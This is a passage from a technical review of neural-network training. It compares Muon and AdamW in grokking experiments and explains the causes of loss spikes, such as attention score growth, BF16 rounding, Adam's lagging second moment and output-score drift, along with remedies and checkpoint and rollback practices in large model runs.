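Depth needs a similar correction. In a network of L residual blocks, each block adds to the signal, so the changes made in one step add up too. The usual remedy is to multiply each block's output by L^(−α) and the learning rate by L^(α−1), with α between ½ and 1. The total change is then proportional to

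L × L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1

whatever the depth. A framework called CompleteP recommends α = 1 for Adam, which scales each block by 1/L, as Hanin and Rolnick's analysis of starting weights also suggested, and leaves the learning rate unchanged.

Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, extended this to Scion, a close relative of Muon. They prove that its best learning rate doesn't change with width and that the 1/L rule works for depth. In their experiments, rates chosen on small networks carried over to larger ones for text and images. They also describe other 2026 extensions, including one for Muon that holds the size of each weight matrix fixed and transfers the rate across width, depth and amount of training data.

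The theory behind μP is less settled than its use. Pot and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Adam which found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly, at the start of training. For most of the run, weight decay kept the changes similar across network widths, and μP acted mainly as an extra warm-up.

Experiments on learning-rate transfer measure which learning rate gives the lowest loss, not how many seeds succeed. They are still relevant to success counts because the effect of an unsuitable learning rate can be mistaken for an effect of network size, as may have happened in the parity and cellular-automaton experiments.

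### Memorising first, generalising later

Some small networks memorise their training examples long before they learn the underlying rule. Their accuracy on new examples stays near chance for thousands of steps and then rises to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. Researchers often study it with addition modulo a prime number, which works like adding hours on a clock.

In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) found that networks generalised after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW across several grokking tasks. They didn't report how many runs failed, so the result is only about speed.

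Wang separated Muon into its two parts, orthogonalising and scaling by γ, and trained a one-layer transformer with each. A run succeeded when its accuracy on new examples reached 95%. At the lowest learning rate, 0.0003, some seeds failed:

| Optimiser | Successful seeds | Average steps to 95%, successful seeds only |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3 of 4 | 6,750 |
| Full Muon | 4 of 4 | 5,481 |
| Orthogonalising only | 4 of 4 | 5,925 |
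| Scaling only | 1 of 4 | 4,775 |

Scaling alone looks fastest only because the average leaves out the three seeds that failed. Since γ is a fixed number for each matrix, scaling alone is just SGD with momentum and a different learning rate for some of the matrices.

Four seeds are too few to establish that the success probabilities differ. If both parts were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 4 of 4 against 1 of 4 would occur about 14% of the time. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, every version succeeded with all four seeds, so the failures at the low rate may have been slow runs that ran out of steps.

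The evidence that orthogonalising increases speed is stronger. At a rate of 0.001, with five seeds, orthogonalising alone took 1,744 steps, compared with 2,372 for AdamW and 3,088 for scaling alone. But full Muon did worse than AdamW on subtraction, where it succeeded with four of five seeds and took 8,925 steps on average, while AdamW succeeded with all five and took 5,850.

A month later, *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi, 2026) varied the settings instead of the seed. All nine Muon settings generalised, compared with seven of 11 for AdamW. Each setting was run with only one seed, so these counts show how well each optimiser tolerated different settings but can't give a success probability. The two optimisers were also tested on different ranges of settings, so a few poor choices could have lowered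 AdamW's count.

Which optimiser succeeds more often depends on whether a run only has to reach 95% accuracy on new examples or also has to stay there. All nine Muon runs reached 95%, but all of them later fell below it, in the worst case to 0.8%. Seven of the 11 AdamW runs reached 95%, and three of those never fell below it again.

Janati and colleagues then ran five seeds at one chosen setting for each optimiser, and every run generalised. The median time to generalise was 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. Muon's fastest and slowest seeds were only 100 steps apart, compared with 7,700 for AdamW. But each Muon run later fell below 95% at between 137 and 321 checks, while four of the five AdamW runs did so at only one or two.

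Wang, by contrast, describes Muon as stable at a learning rate of 0.001. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Wang | Janati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | addition modulo 97 | addition modulo 113 |
| Share of number pairs used for training | 40% | 30% |
| Muon's learning rate | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.03 in the five-seed comparison |
| Stability of full Muon | no later drop in the main runs at 0.001 | later drops in all nine settings |

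Run length probably explains much of the disagreement. Janati and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, while no average time in Wang's main comparison is above 5,000. Wang's separate test of several learning rates includes times above 7,700 steps, so those runs were probably longer. In them, Muon did lose accuracy at a learning rate of 0.001. It first reached 95% accuracy after 1,856 steps on average, but stayed above that level only from step 4,744.

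The higher learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Janati and colleagues lowered it tenfold, to 0.003, and all five seeds still collapsed by step 100,000. Their network also had no normalisation layers. Muon's own updates may not have caused the collapses. In the five collapses they examined most closely, the damaging step was in the output layer, which AdamW was training.

How precisely Muon orthogonalises also matters. When Wang used one round of matrix multiplication instead of five, networks reached 95% about 20% sooner, but training later collapsed on six of eight seeds.

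### Muon in large models

Language-model developers adopted Muon mainly because models trained with it learn more from the same amount of text. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the team's earlier experiments, Muon had performed substantially better than AdamW for the same computing budget. But in *Muon^p* (2026), Muon ended behind AdamW in fine-tuning, even on a model pretrained with Muon.

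Muon proved less stable than AdamW as models grew. When the Kimi team trained a model with 53 billion weights, its largest attention scores (the numbers that determine how strongly one token attends to another) passed 1,000, a level that often leads to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence. Their cure, QK-Clip, checks each attention head after every step. If the head's largest score S is above a threshold τ, the program multiplies both its query weights and its key weights by

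√(τ / S)

The score is a product of queries and keys, so shrinking both sets of weights brings it down to about τ. With τ = 100 and S = 400, clipping halves both sets of weights, which cuts the score to a quarter. Kimi K2's more complicated form of attention needs a slightly different version of clipping. According to *Kimi K2*, clipping affected 12.7% of the heads at least once in the first 70,000 steps and none after that.

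The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is impressive for a run of that size, but one success is compatible with a success probability as low as 21%, and the team didn't train the same model without clipping. In a smaller test, clipping made almost no difference to the loss, so it seems to do little harm. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using the same method. But clipping isn't always needed. In *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026), attention scores hardly grew when a model learned from its own outputs, and clipping made one variant of Muon worse.

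QK-Clip limits only the query and key weights. Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Musec*, argue that the underlying problem is Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak directions, which amplifies weak ones and makes weights grow throughout the network. Their method replaces each singular value σ of the momentum with

min(σ, D)

so it limits strong directions without amplifying weak ones. With D = 0.5, singular values of 2, 0.5 and 0.01 become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, whereas Muon would make them all 1. In practice they use a smooth approximation, which is faster to compute.

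The comparison used language models of three sizes, from 491 million to 1.63 billion weights. At the highest learning rate, plain Muon failed at all three sizes. Muon with QK-Clip failed at two and ended with a much higher loss at the third, while Musec trained stably at all three. In the middle-sized model, the largest singular values of the weight matrices reached 300 to 400 with Muon but stayed below 10 with Musec.

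At well-chosen learning rates, the methods ended with similar losses, so Musec's main benefit is a wider range of usable rates. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of seeds for these results. They also tuned Musec's threshold D over six values, which gave them more chances to find a good setting for Musec than for Muon.

Another cure targets mixture-of-experts models, in which some subnetworks, or *experts*, may receive few tokens or none at a given step. Fujitake (2026), in *EnergyCal*, measures how close the orthogonalised momentum of an expert's matrix comes to having all its singular values equal to 1. If ρ is the average of their squares, the method multiplies the step by

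min(1, (ρ / 0.8)ᵖ)

where p is ½ or 1. With p = 1, a matrix with ρ = 0.4 takes half its normal step.

Fujitake trained a model with 4 billion weights from three seeds per method. Plain Muon averaged 11.7 loss spikes per run, compared with 3.0 for p = ½ and 1.7 for p = 1. The total size of the spikes fell by about 96%. Perplexity improved only slightly, from 24.3 to 24.2. All nine runs finished, so the experiment gives no evidence of a higher success probability. The average step was only 3–4% smaller. Fujitake didn't test applying that same reduction to every expert, so it is also unclear whether choosing which experts to slow down matters.

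A different variant, MuonH, keeps each weight matrix at a fixed overall size. In *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026), plain Muon diverged in some settings, while MuonH kept weights, activations and attention scores within bounds and reached the lowest validation loss. But MuonH doesn't always prevent spikes. Fujitake's language model had 37 spikes per run with MuonH, which EnergyCal reduced to about three.

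### The same function with different weights

An optimiser can update two networks differently even if they give identical outputs. For example, doubling a transformer's query weights and halving its key weights leaves every attention score unchanged. But it halves the gradient for the query weights and doubles the gradient for the key weights, as Kim (2026) explains in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*.

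A product of two weights, a × b, shows the effect. Suppose Adam lowers each weight by 0.01. If both start at 1, the product falls from 1 to 0.98. If they start at 10 and 0.1, the product also starts at 1 but falls to 0.90, about five times as far. To keep the two products equal, the larger weight would need a larger step and the smaller weight a smaller one. Kim proves that no standard optimiser does this with a shared learning rate. The proof covers SGD, Adam and others whose steps don't grow as gradients shrink, which should include Muon.

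Kim tested the consequences on a language model with 124 million weights. After 10,000 training steps, Kim copied the model, rescaled the copy's paired matrices without changing its predictions, and trained both versions for another 5,000 steps with a fresh AdamW optimiser. The rescaled version was worse on all seven seeds, with an average perplexity of 24.62 compared with 20.84 for the original. Rebalancing each pair so that both matrices had the same overall size brought the perplexity back to 20.85.

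This is an effect on the final score, and Kim imposed the imbalance deliberately. Without the imposed imbalance, rebalancing made almost no difference. But imbalances also arise in ordinary training. In the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the sizes of the query and key matrices came to differ by a factor of up to about six in the deeper layers.

The result may also matter for the chance that training succeeds, because the smallest Game of Life network has the same freedom. Two sets of starting weights that compute the same function could therefore have different chances of success.

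### Learning without backpropagation

SGD, Adam and Muon all depend on *backpropagation*, the standard method of computing gradients. It sends the output error back through the network using the same weights that carried the signal forward. If e is the error signal at one layer and W is the matrix leading into it, the layer before receives

Wᵀe

multiplied by the slope of each unit's response. The ᵀ means that the matrix runs in reverse. Brains probably can't do this, because it would require return connections that constantly match the forward ones. *Feedback alignment* replaces Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix. It can still work, because the forward weights may come to line up with the random ones during training.

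In *How to Train Your Wide Neural Network Without Backprop*, Boopathy and Fiete (2022) compared feedback alignment with backpropagation and with learning rules of their own. One of these rules, Align-ada, computes the backward path once from the starting weights and keeps it fixed. They prove that the difference between its outputs and those of gradient descent shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the network's width.

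In experiments on small images, Align-ada performed nearly as well as backpropagation in wide networks and better than feedback alignment. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its training loss stayed close to that of backpropagation, while feedback alignment did much worse. With very little training data, Align-ada scored higher than backpropagation. All the rules failed at the same learning rate, so none allowed larger steps than the others.

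Boopathy and Fiete measured accuracy and loss, so their results don't show which learning rule succeeds from more random seeds. They also used a setup in which a wide network's weights barely move from their starting values. Sparse parity would be a harder test for Align-ada, because a network must change its features to learn it.

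## Why do runs that were going well suddenly diverge?

A run with good starting weights and a suitable optimiser can still fail after a long period of steady progress. Researchers have traced such failures mainly to three quantities that can go wrong while the loss still looks normal: the scores inside attention, Adam's average of squared gradients, and the scores a language model's output layer gives each possible next token. The evidence is strongest where researchers changed one of these quantities and the failure appeared or disappeared. In other cases, they have only seen the quantity change at about the same time as the loss.

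### Brief spikes and permanent divergence

Many loss spikes do little harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a 300-billion-weight model called Ling, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and barely affect the model, from wide ones, which last longer and can lower benchmark scores almost to the level of guessing. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), a model with 546 billion weights recovered from most of its spikes within about a dozen steps. A 65-billion-weight model had milder instability, and models with 7 and 30 billion weights never diverged explosively.

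In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Zaiqian Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) describe "time bombs", runs in which the loss falls normally for most of training, then climbs steadily and never recovers. Two of their models with 404 million weights had almost the same loss for most of 96 billion tokens, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to rise. Models with 28 million weights finished runs of 4 billion tokens before any serious damage appeared, but diverged in runs of 16 billion tokens.

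### Large-model failures in small models

Nobody can afford to repeat a very large run dozens of times to find out why it failed. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that two kinds of divergence known from large models also occur in small ones, some with only a few million weights, if the learning rate is high enough. They trained each size at seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and summarised the results as

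sensitivity = average over the seven rates of ( min(final loss, starting loss) − best loss )

If a model reached its best loss at five of seven learning rates and learned nothing at the other two, its sensitivity would be two sevenths of the gap between its starting loss and its best loss.

Sensitivity to the learning rate rose with model size, and faster with depth than with width. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that adding layers made runs on noisy text diverge, while adding width had little effect. Without special precautions, larger models also diverged at lower learning rates, so raising a small model's learning rate partly reproduces the instability of a larger one. The μP rules kept the best learning rate steady across sizes but didn't reduce the sensitivity.

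Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a failure. Every model whose largest attention score had passed 10,000 had diverged. A curve fitted to the smaller models suggested that a model with 4.8 billion weights would pass that level at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained it, and it diverged. A correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, but it doesn't show that the scores caused the failure.

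### Attention that fixes on one token

An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each a list of d numbers, divided by √d. A function called *softmax* turns the scores z into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores ten times as large give the first token 99.995%.

Large scores also make the network very sensitive to small changes. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1,010 and 1,000. Lowering the higher score by 2% moves almost all the attention to the other token. With scores of 1.01 and 1, the same change lowers the first token's weight only from 50.2% to 49.7%. Large scores can therefore raise the curvature of the loss until the learning rate exceeds the stability limit.

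Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, measured how concentrated attention was by its entropy,

entropy = −Σ (weight × log weight)

which is zero when one token gets all the attention. Low entropy and unstable training occurred together in many models, but that is only a correlation. They then multiplied an image classifier's attention scores by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, during warm-up, entropy fell almost to zero, the curvature passed the stability limit and training became unstable. At epoch 50 the curvature stayed below the limit and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy. A sudden concentration of attention can therefore cause instability, at least early in training.

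In a similar test, Wortsman and colleagues forced the largest attention score in a network of 10 million weights to chosen values. The loss worsened at around 1,000. At 10,000, the network did worse than one with no attention or hidden layers, which predicts each token from the previous token alone. But scores also grew out of control in a version of attention without softmax, so attention concentrating on one token can't be the whole explanation.

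The usual remedy is *query-key normalisation*, which rescales every query and key to a mean square of 1 before multiplying them. Each query and key then has length √d, so no score can exceed √d (8 when d = 64) unless learned gains enlarge it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) adopted this method after image models with about 8 billion weights diverged within a few thousand steps, with nearly all their attention on single tokens. Normalisation prevented the divergence. It also let Wortsman and colleagues train a language model with 1.2 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.3. In *IntFold* (2025), a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, loss spikes became much rarer with query-key normalisation and extra normalisation around each block.

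### Rounding errors in attention

Attention scores can also grow because of rounding errors. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a GPT-2 model whose loss exploded after several thousand steps. It used the 16-bit format BF16 and *flash attention*, a fast method that computes attention in blocks. They replayed the same batches in the same order and changed one part of the calculation at a time. Training still failed when they stopped dividing the calculation into blocks. Using flash attention in only the second layer was enough to cause the failure, and replacing it in only that layer prevented it. Computing attention's output in 32-bit precision also prevented it. The rounding errors tended to point in the same direction, so they built up from step to step instead of cancelling.

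In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Junlin Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure much later in training. Their 450-million-weight model trained normally for 25 billion tokens before its gradient grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than with 32-bit attention. At a checkpoint from the unstable period, they recomputed the attention gradients of only two of the 24 layers in 32-bit precision. The size of the model's whole gradient fell more than a hundredfold, so nearly all of it had been numerical error.

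Attention weights always add up to 1, so the gradients for one query's scores should sum to zero. Part of the error arises because rounding each gradient to 16 bits leaves a small remainder, which adds a false term to the query's gradient in the direction of the average key. Larger keys make this term larger, and the resulting errors can enlarge the keys further.

In the comparison, typical scores in the two layers rose above 10,000 in all three versions of the calculation that kept this error, but stayed below 10 in both accurate versions. One of the three still trained stably to the end, so a smooth loss curve doesn't prove that the gradients are right. Restoring the zero sum gave the same final loss as 32-bit attention and slowed each step by 4.7%, compared with 33% for an optimised 32-bit version.

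### Adam's outdated average

Adam divides by the square root of v, a running average of the squared gradient, which adjusts slowly when the gradient suddenly grows. Suppose a gradient has been steady at 1 and jumps to 10. With β₂ = 0.999, v rises only from 1 to 1.099, so the gradient divided by √v is about 9.5 times its usual value. With β₂ = 0.95, v rises to 5.95 and the gradient divided by √v is only about 4.1 times its usual value. Momentum spreads this increase over several steps.

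*Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) measured this lag as

RMS = √( average of g² / v )

which is near 1 when v is up to date. In models that match images to text, 28 of 30 loss spikes came one to eight steps after a jump in RMS in the layer that first reads the image. The chance of a loss spike falling in such a window by coincidence was about 1%. The timing suggests a cause but doesn't prove one. The experiments also include interventions, however. Lowering β₂ removed the spikes, though too low a value slowed learning. Dividing the learning rate by RMS whenever it was above 1 also removed them, and gave better accuracy than capping the gradient.

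A loss spike can occur without a sudden change in the data. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai et al., 2025) reproduced one on a simple bowl-shaped loss with no data. As the weight approached the bottom, its gradient shrank, and so did v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. This made the steps larger, and with β₂ = 0.99 they became too large for the curvature at step 782. The gradient then began to grow, but v was still made up almost entirely of older values and kept falling until step 845. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v reacted at once, and the loss only wobbled.

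They found the same pattern in a language model with 187 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens. It had several spikes with β₂ = 0.999 and fewer with lower values. In a smaller network, raising ε (the constant added to √v) to 0.1 at the start of a spike stopped the spike. This supports their explanation more directly than changing β₂ does, because a larger ε limits the step even when v is too small. But raising ε doesn't always help. Wortsman and colleagues found that a model with 4.8 billion weights, trained at a learning rate of 0.3, diverged when they raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, while lowering it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss.

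A lower β₂ doesn't prevent every failure either. Qiu and Yao's model exploded with β₂ = 0.95, and the time bombs also occurred at that value.

### Output scores that drift

The output layer also uses softmax, which turns one score per token into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The ordinary loss therefore doesn't constrain the average score. In Wortsman and colleagues' models without weight decay, the output scores became very negative late in training and the loss diverged at every model size.

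The remedy, *z-loss*, came from Google's PaLM language model. It adds a penalty to the loss,

10⁻⁴ × (log Z)², with Z = Σ exp(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the score of token i. Lowering every score by 100 lowers log Z by 100. If log Z starts at zero, the penalty rises from 0 to 1. A shift of 10 costs only 0.01. Wortsman and colleagues found that z-loss prevented the divergence.

It isn't obvious why a penalty should help, since the shift leaves every prediction unchanged. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues offered an answer in October 2026. They start from the gradient for the output weights of token i,

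(pᵢ − yᵢ) × h

where h is the signal entering the output layer, pᵢ is the token's predicted probability, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The p's and the y's each add up to 1, so the gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct, the values of p − y are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, which sum to zero. A step of SGD lowers two scores and raises the other by the same total, so the average score doesn't change. Adam first divides each value by that token's √v, which is typically small for a rare token. If √v is 1, 1 and 0.1, the values become 0.7, −0.8 and 1.0, which sum to 0.9, so the step lowers the average score. Over a long run, such shifts can add up to a large drift.

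With exact arithmetic, it wouldn't matter if all the scores drifted by the same amount, but BF16 keeps only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. If two tokens have scores of 0 and 1, their probabilities are 27% and 73%. If both scores drift down by 1,025, they should become −1,025 and −1,024, and the probabilities should stay the same. In BF16 both scores round to −1,024, so each token gets 50%, and no later step can recover the difference.

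### Testing the rounding explanation

To test this, Zaiqian Chen and colleagues changed only the precision of the output layer. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the number usually considered the best use of computing power for models that size. The usual *mixed* setting stores weights in 32 bits but multiplies them in 16. Their *full* 16-bit setting also stores the output layer's weights in 16 bits. They counted a run as failed if, in its second half, the evaluation loss was at least 0.01 above its previous best at three checks in a row.

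| Learning rate | Failures, 32-bit | Failures, mixed 16-bit | Failures, full 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A dash marks a combination without a reported result. Lower precision made runs fail at lower learning rates, and at the highest rate it also made them fail earlier. The Wilson interval for the failure probability is 57% to 100% when all five runs fail and 0% to 43% when none do, so the difference at a learning rate of 0.1 is unlikely to be luck, though 32-bit runs might still fail sometimes. The output scores grew in the 32-bit runs too, so growth alone wasn't enough to make them fail within 16 billion tokens.

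Removing the drift also worked. SGD with momentum doesn't rescale each weight separately, so it keeps the zero sum. With SGD with momentum on the output layer and AdamW on everything else, all five seeds remained stable in mixed precision at a learning rate of 0.1. Z-loss worked too, as did subtracting the average of the output weights after every step. In the 404-million-weight models, only SGD with momentum kept training stable at the highest learning rate. But with the output layer in full 16-bit precision, the loss fell more slowly and ended higher than with the other two remedies.

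Drift may not be the only source of the rounding problem. Another group had designed a corrected softmax to fix a different rounding error, in the gradient of the loss. It prevented all five failures in mixed precision, even though the scores kept growing. In full 16-bit precision, it only delayed the failures. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues used higher learning rates than normal to provoke failures, and they acknowledge that larger models at ordinary rates may behave differently.

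### Bad batches and learnable gains

The batch just before a loss spike is an obvious possible cause. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues examined one spike in a model with 162 million weights. The text ended in "Command", and the next token should have been "ery", to make "Commandery". The model gave an enormous score to the unrelated token "ible", and its loss on that prediction was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7.

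Removing such text didn't solve the problem. The researchers skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but the spikes soon returned. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses hid the large spikes, but the model learned less well. PaLM's developers had already found that the batches around a spike caused none when replayed from a different checkpoint. A batch can therefore trigger a spike only when the network's weights or optimiser state are already unstable.

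The normalisation layers made more difference. Many networks multiply each normalised signal by a trained number, called a *learnable gain*. Zaiqian Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same seed and settings, except that only one had gains. All five models without gains had spikes, while the five with gains trained smoothly. The gains also greatly reduced the drift of the output scores. The experiment shows that gains can prevent brief spikes, but not that they do so by reducing the drift. Gains don't prevent time bombs, which occurred in models that had gains.

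Near the limit of stability, the seed can decide the outcome. One model without gains had spikes, while another with the same settings but a different seed had none. In models with 404 million weights and no gains, the final loss had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across five seeds when AdamW trained the output layer, and less than 0.01 when SGD with a momentum of 0.99 trained it. The share of steps that counted as spikes was similar (0.085% and 0.069%), so counting spikes is a poor way to judge how much damage they do.

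### Spikes in a deep chemistry model

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports loss spikes during the training of MIST, a family of models with up to 1.8 billion weights that learn chemistry by filling in hidden parts of molecules written as text. After a spike, the loss didn't recover by itself, and the model failed to converge.

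Spikes never occurred in models with fewer than ten layers and seemed more likely as depth increased. Together, lowering β₂ in the optimiser, a relative of Adam for large batches, and normalising before each block removed the spikes. Ablation tests indicated that both changes were important. A much lower learning rate also prevented spikes but led to a worse final loss, and stronger weight decay only delayed them. The spikes occurred with several data orders, on three types of GPU and with different ways of splitting molecules into tokens.

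Switching from mixed 16-bit to full 32-bit precision had no effect, so rounding probably wasn't the cause here. Lowering β₂ worked, which fits the explanation based on Adam's outdated average, but the team didn't test that mechanism directly. The team suspects that the weight matrices in the middle layers deteriorate, but the evidence is only a correlation. By one measure, the matrices in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, became abnormally similar immediately after a spike, so the change could be a result of the spike rather than its cause.

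## How do checkpoints rescue a failing run?

When a GPU breaks or the loss diverges, developers can resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run, so they lose hours or days of work instead of the whole run. Resuming is enough to recover fully from a broken GPU, but it may not fix unstable training, because the saved weights may already be close to the next loss spike.

### What a checkpoint contains

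To continue as if nothing had happened, a run needs four things from its checkpoint:

- the weights
- the optimiser's state, which for Adam means two running averages per weight
- the position in the training data, without which the run would repeat or skip some text
- the state of the random number generators, which control later choices such as dropout

The optimiser's state is usually larger than the weights. In 32-bit numbers, each weight takes four bytes and Adam's two averages for it take another eight. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion weights. A full 32-bit checkpoint of that model takes about 4.5 terabytes. The team saved one about every 250 steps. Keeping all 1,800 from its 450,000 steps of pretraining would have taken about 8 petabytes, so the team deleted most of the older ones,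 usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps.

A run can also continue from the weights alone. The K2 team trained its largest model in two phases with different data and discarded the optimiser's state between them. The second phase began with a new warm-up of 1,000 steps.

### How often to save

Frequent saving wastes time on writing, while infrequent saving loses more work in each failure. Suppose each save pauses training for C minutes, the program saves every T minutes, and failures come M minutes apart on average. Saving then takes up C/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another T/(2M). John Young showed in 1974 that the total is lowest at about

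T = √(2 × C × M)

The share of time lost is then √(2C/M).

If each save pauses training for one minute and failures come three hours apart, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes, and the run loses about 11% of its time. Cutting the pause to five seconds would shorten the best interval to 5.5 minutes and reduce the loss to 3%. The formula leaves out the time it takes to notice a failure and restart, which adds to the time lost in each failure however often the program saves.

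An interruption every three hours is realistic for a very large run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours, while training a model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 GPUs. Each GPU accounted for only about one interruption every six years, but the GPUs work in step, so a single failure can stop them all. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. If each save had taken a minute, about 10% of the time would have been lost even before counting restarts, so Meta's saves were probably faster.

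Smaller jobs fail less often. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs. If each save takes one minute, such a job would lose 6.5% of its time. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware faults almost every week on 480 GPUs. At one fault a week, the best interval between saves is over two hours, and the loss is only 1.4%.

### Broken machines

About 78% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and another 13% came from software bugs. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. *LLM360 K2* reports keeping four spare servers, swapping one in when another failed, and resuming from the latest checkpoint. The saved weights were sound, so going back further would only have wasted more work.

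Some faults are harder to recognise, because a chip can return wrong numbers without stopping. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance detected 38,236 open failures and 5,948 hidden ones in three months. A monitor looked for hidden faults by checking whether the loss or the *gradient norm* (the overall size of the gradient) had risen fivefold. These figures probably cover many jobs, although the paper attributes them to a single job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on useful training. No job could do that with a failure every three minutes. About one failure in seven was hidden, so a jump in the loss doesn't prove that the training recipe is unstable.

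### PaLM and OPT-175B

The loss spiked about 20 times while Google was training PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights. Each time, its developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches. The spike didn't recur at the same point, but if the weights are already unstable, skipping batches may only delay the next spike.

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months while Meta was training OPT-175B. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) estimate that over 70 more restarts happened automatically. When the loss diverged, they lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

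The OPT-175B team used two clues to choose which checkpoint to restart from. They trained the model in a 16-bit format that turns very small gradients into zero, so the program multiplied the loss by a large factor and reduced that factor whenever a number grew too big for the format. When training diverged, the factor tended to collapse towards zero and the signals in the last layer grew sharply. The team therefore chose checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the signals shrank.

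The team also lowered the cap on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped early in training, and tried switching from AdamW to SGD, which soon stopped progress. Since the team usually changed the settings when it went back to a checkpoint, the run doesn't show what rollbacks alone would have achieved.

### Automatic monitoring

Developers now automate much of this work. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the monitor used for an earlier model from the K2 team, with 70 billion weights. The monitor resumes training from a checkpoint saved before a spike in the loss if the loss stays above one threshold for a whole window of steps and passes a higher threshold at least once. These conditions exclude brief spikes and losses that are slightly high but steady, so the run goes back only after wide spikes, which can do lasting damage.

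For the largest K2-Horizon model, a similar program checked the last 35 minutes of training every half hour. It acted if the loss was above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and above 1.2 in at least one of them. Fixed thresholds like these have to change when the normal loss changes. At the end of phase 2 the loss averaged 0.98, so the 0.97 threshold would have filtered out very little.

Monitoring only the loss can also miss problems. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-weight model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 points without a loss spike. The score had recovered by the next evaluation, so a rollback would have been unnecessary.

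AI agents can watch for a wider range of problems. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on its own use of agents, OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October 2026, agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models (summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Because agents still fail at about one monitoring task in five, they are probably safer as an addition to fixed rules than as a replacement.

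### Rollbacks across six models

*K2-Horizon* distinguishes a *restart*, which returns to the latest checkpoint and so rewinds at most 250 steps, from a *rollback*, which goes back further. To count spikes in the same way for every model, the team used

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical distance from the median)

If the noise is normally distributed, the denominator of z equals the standard deviation. A spike episode begins when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one episode, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, giving a z of about 15.

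| Weights | Steps | Spike episodes in the final history | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps | Rollbacks per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
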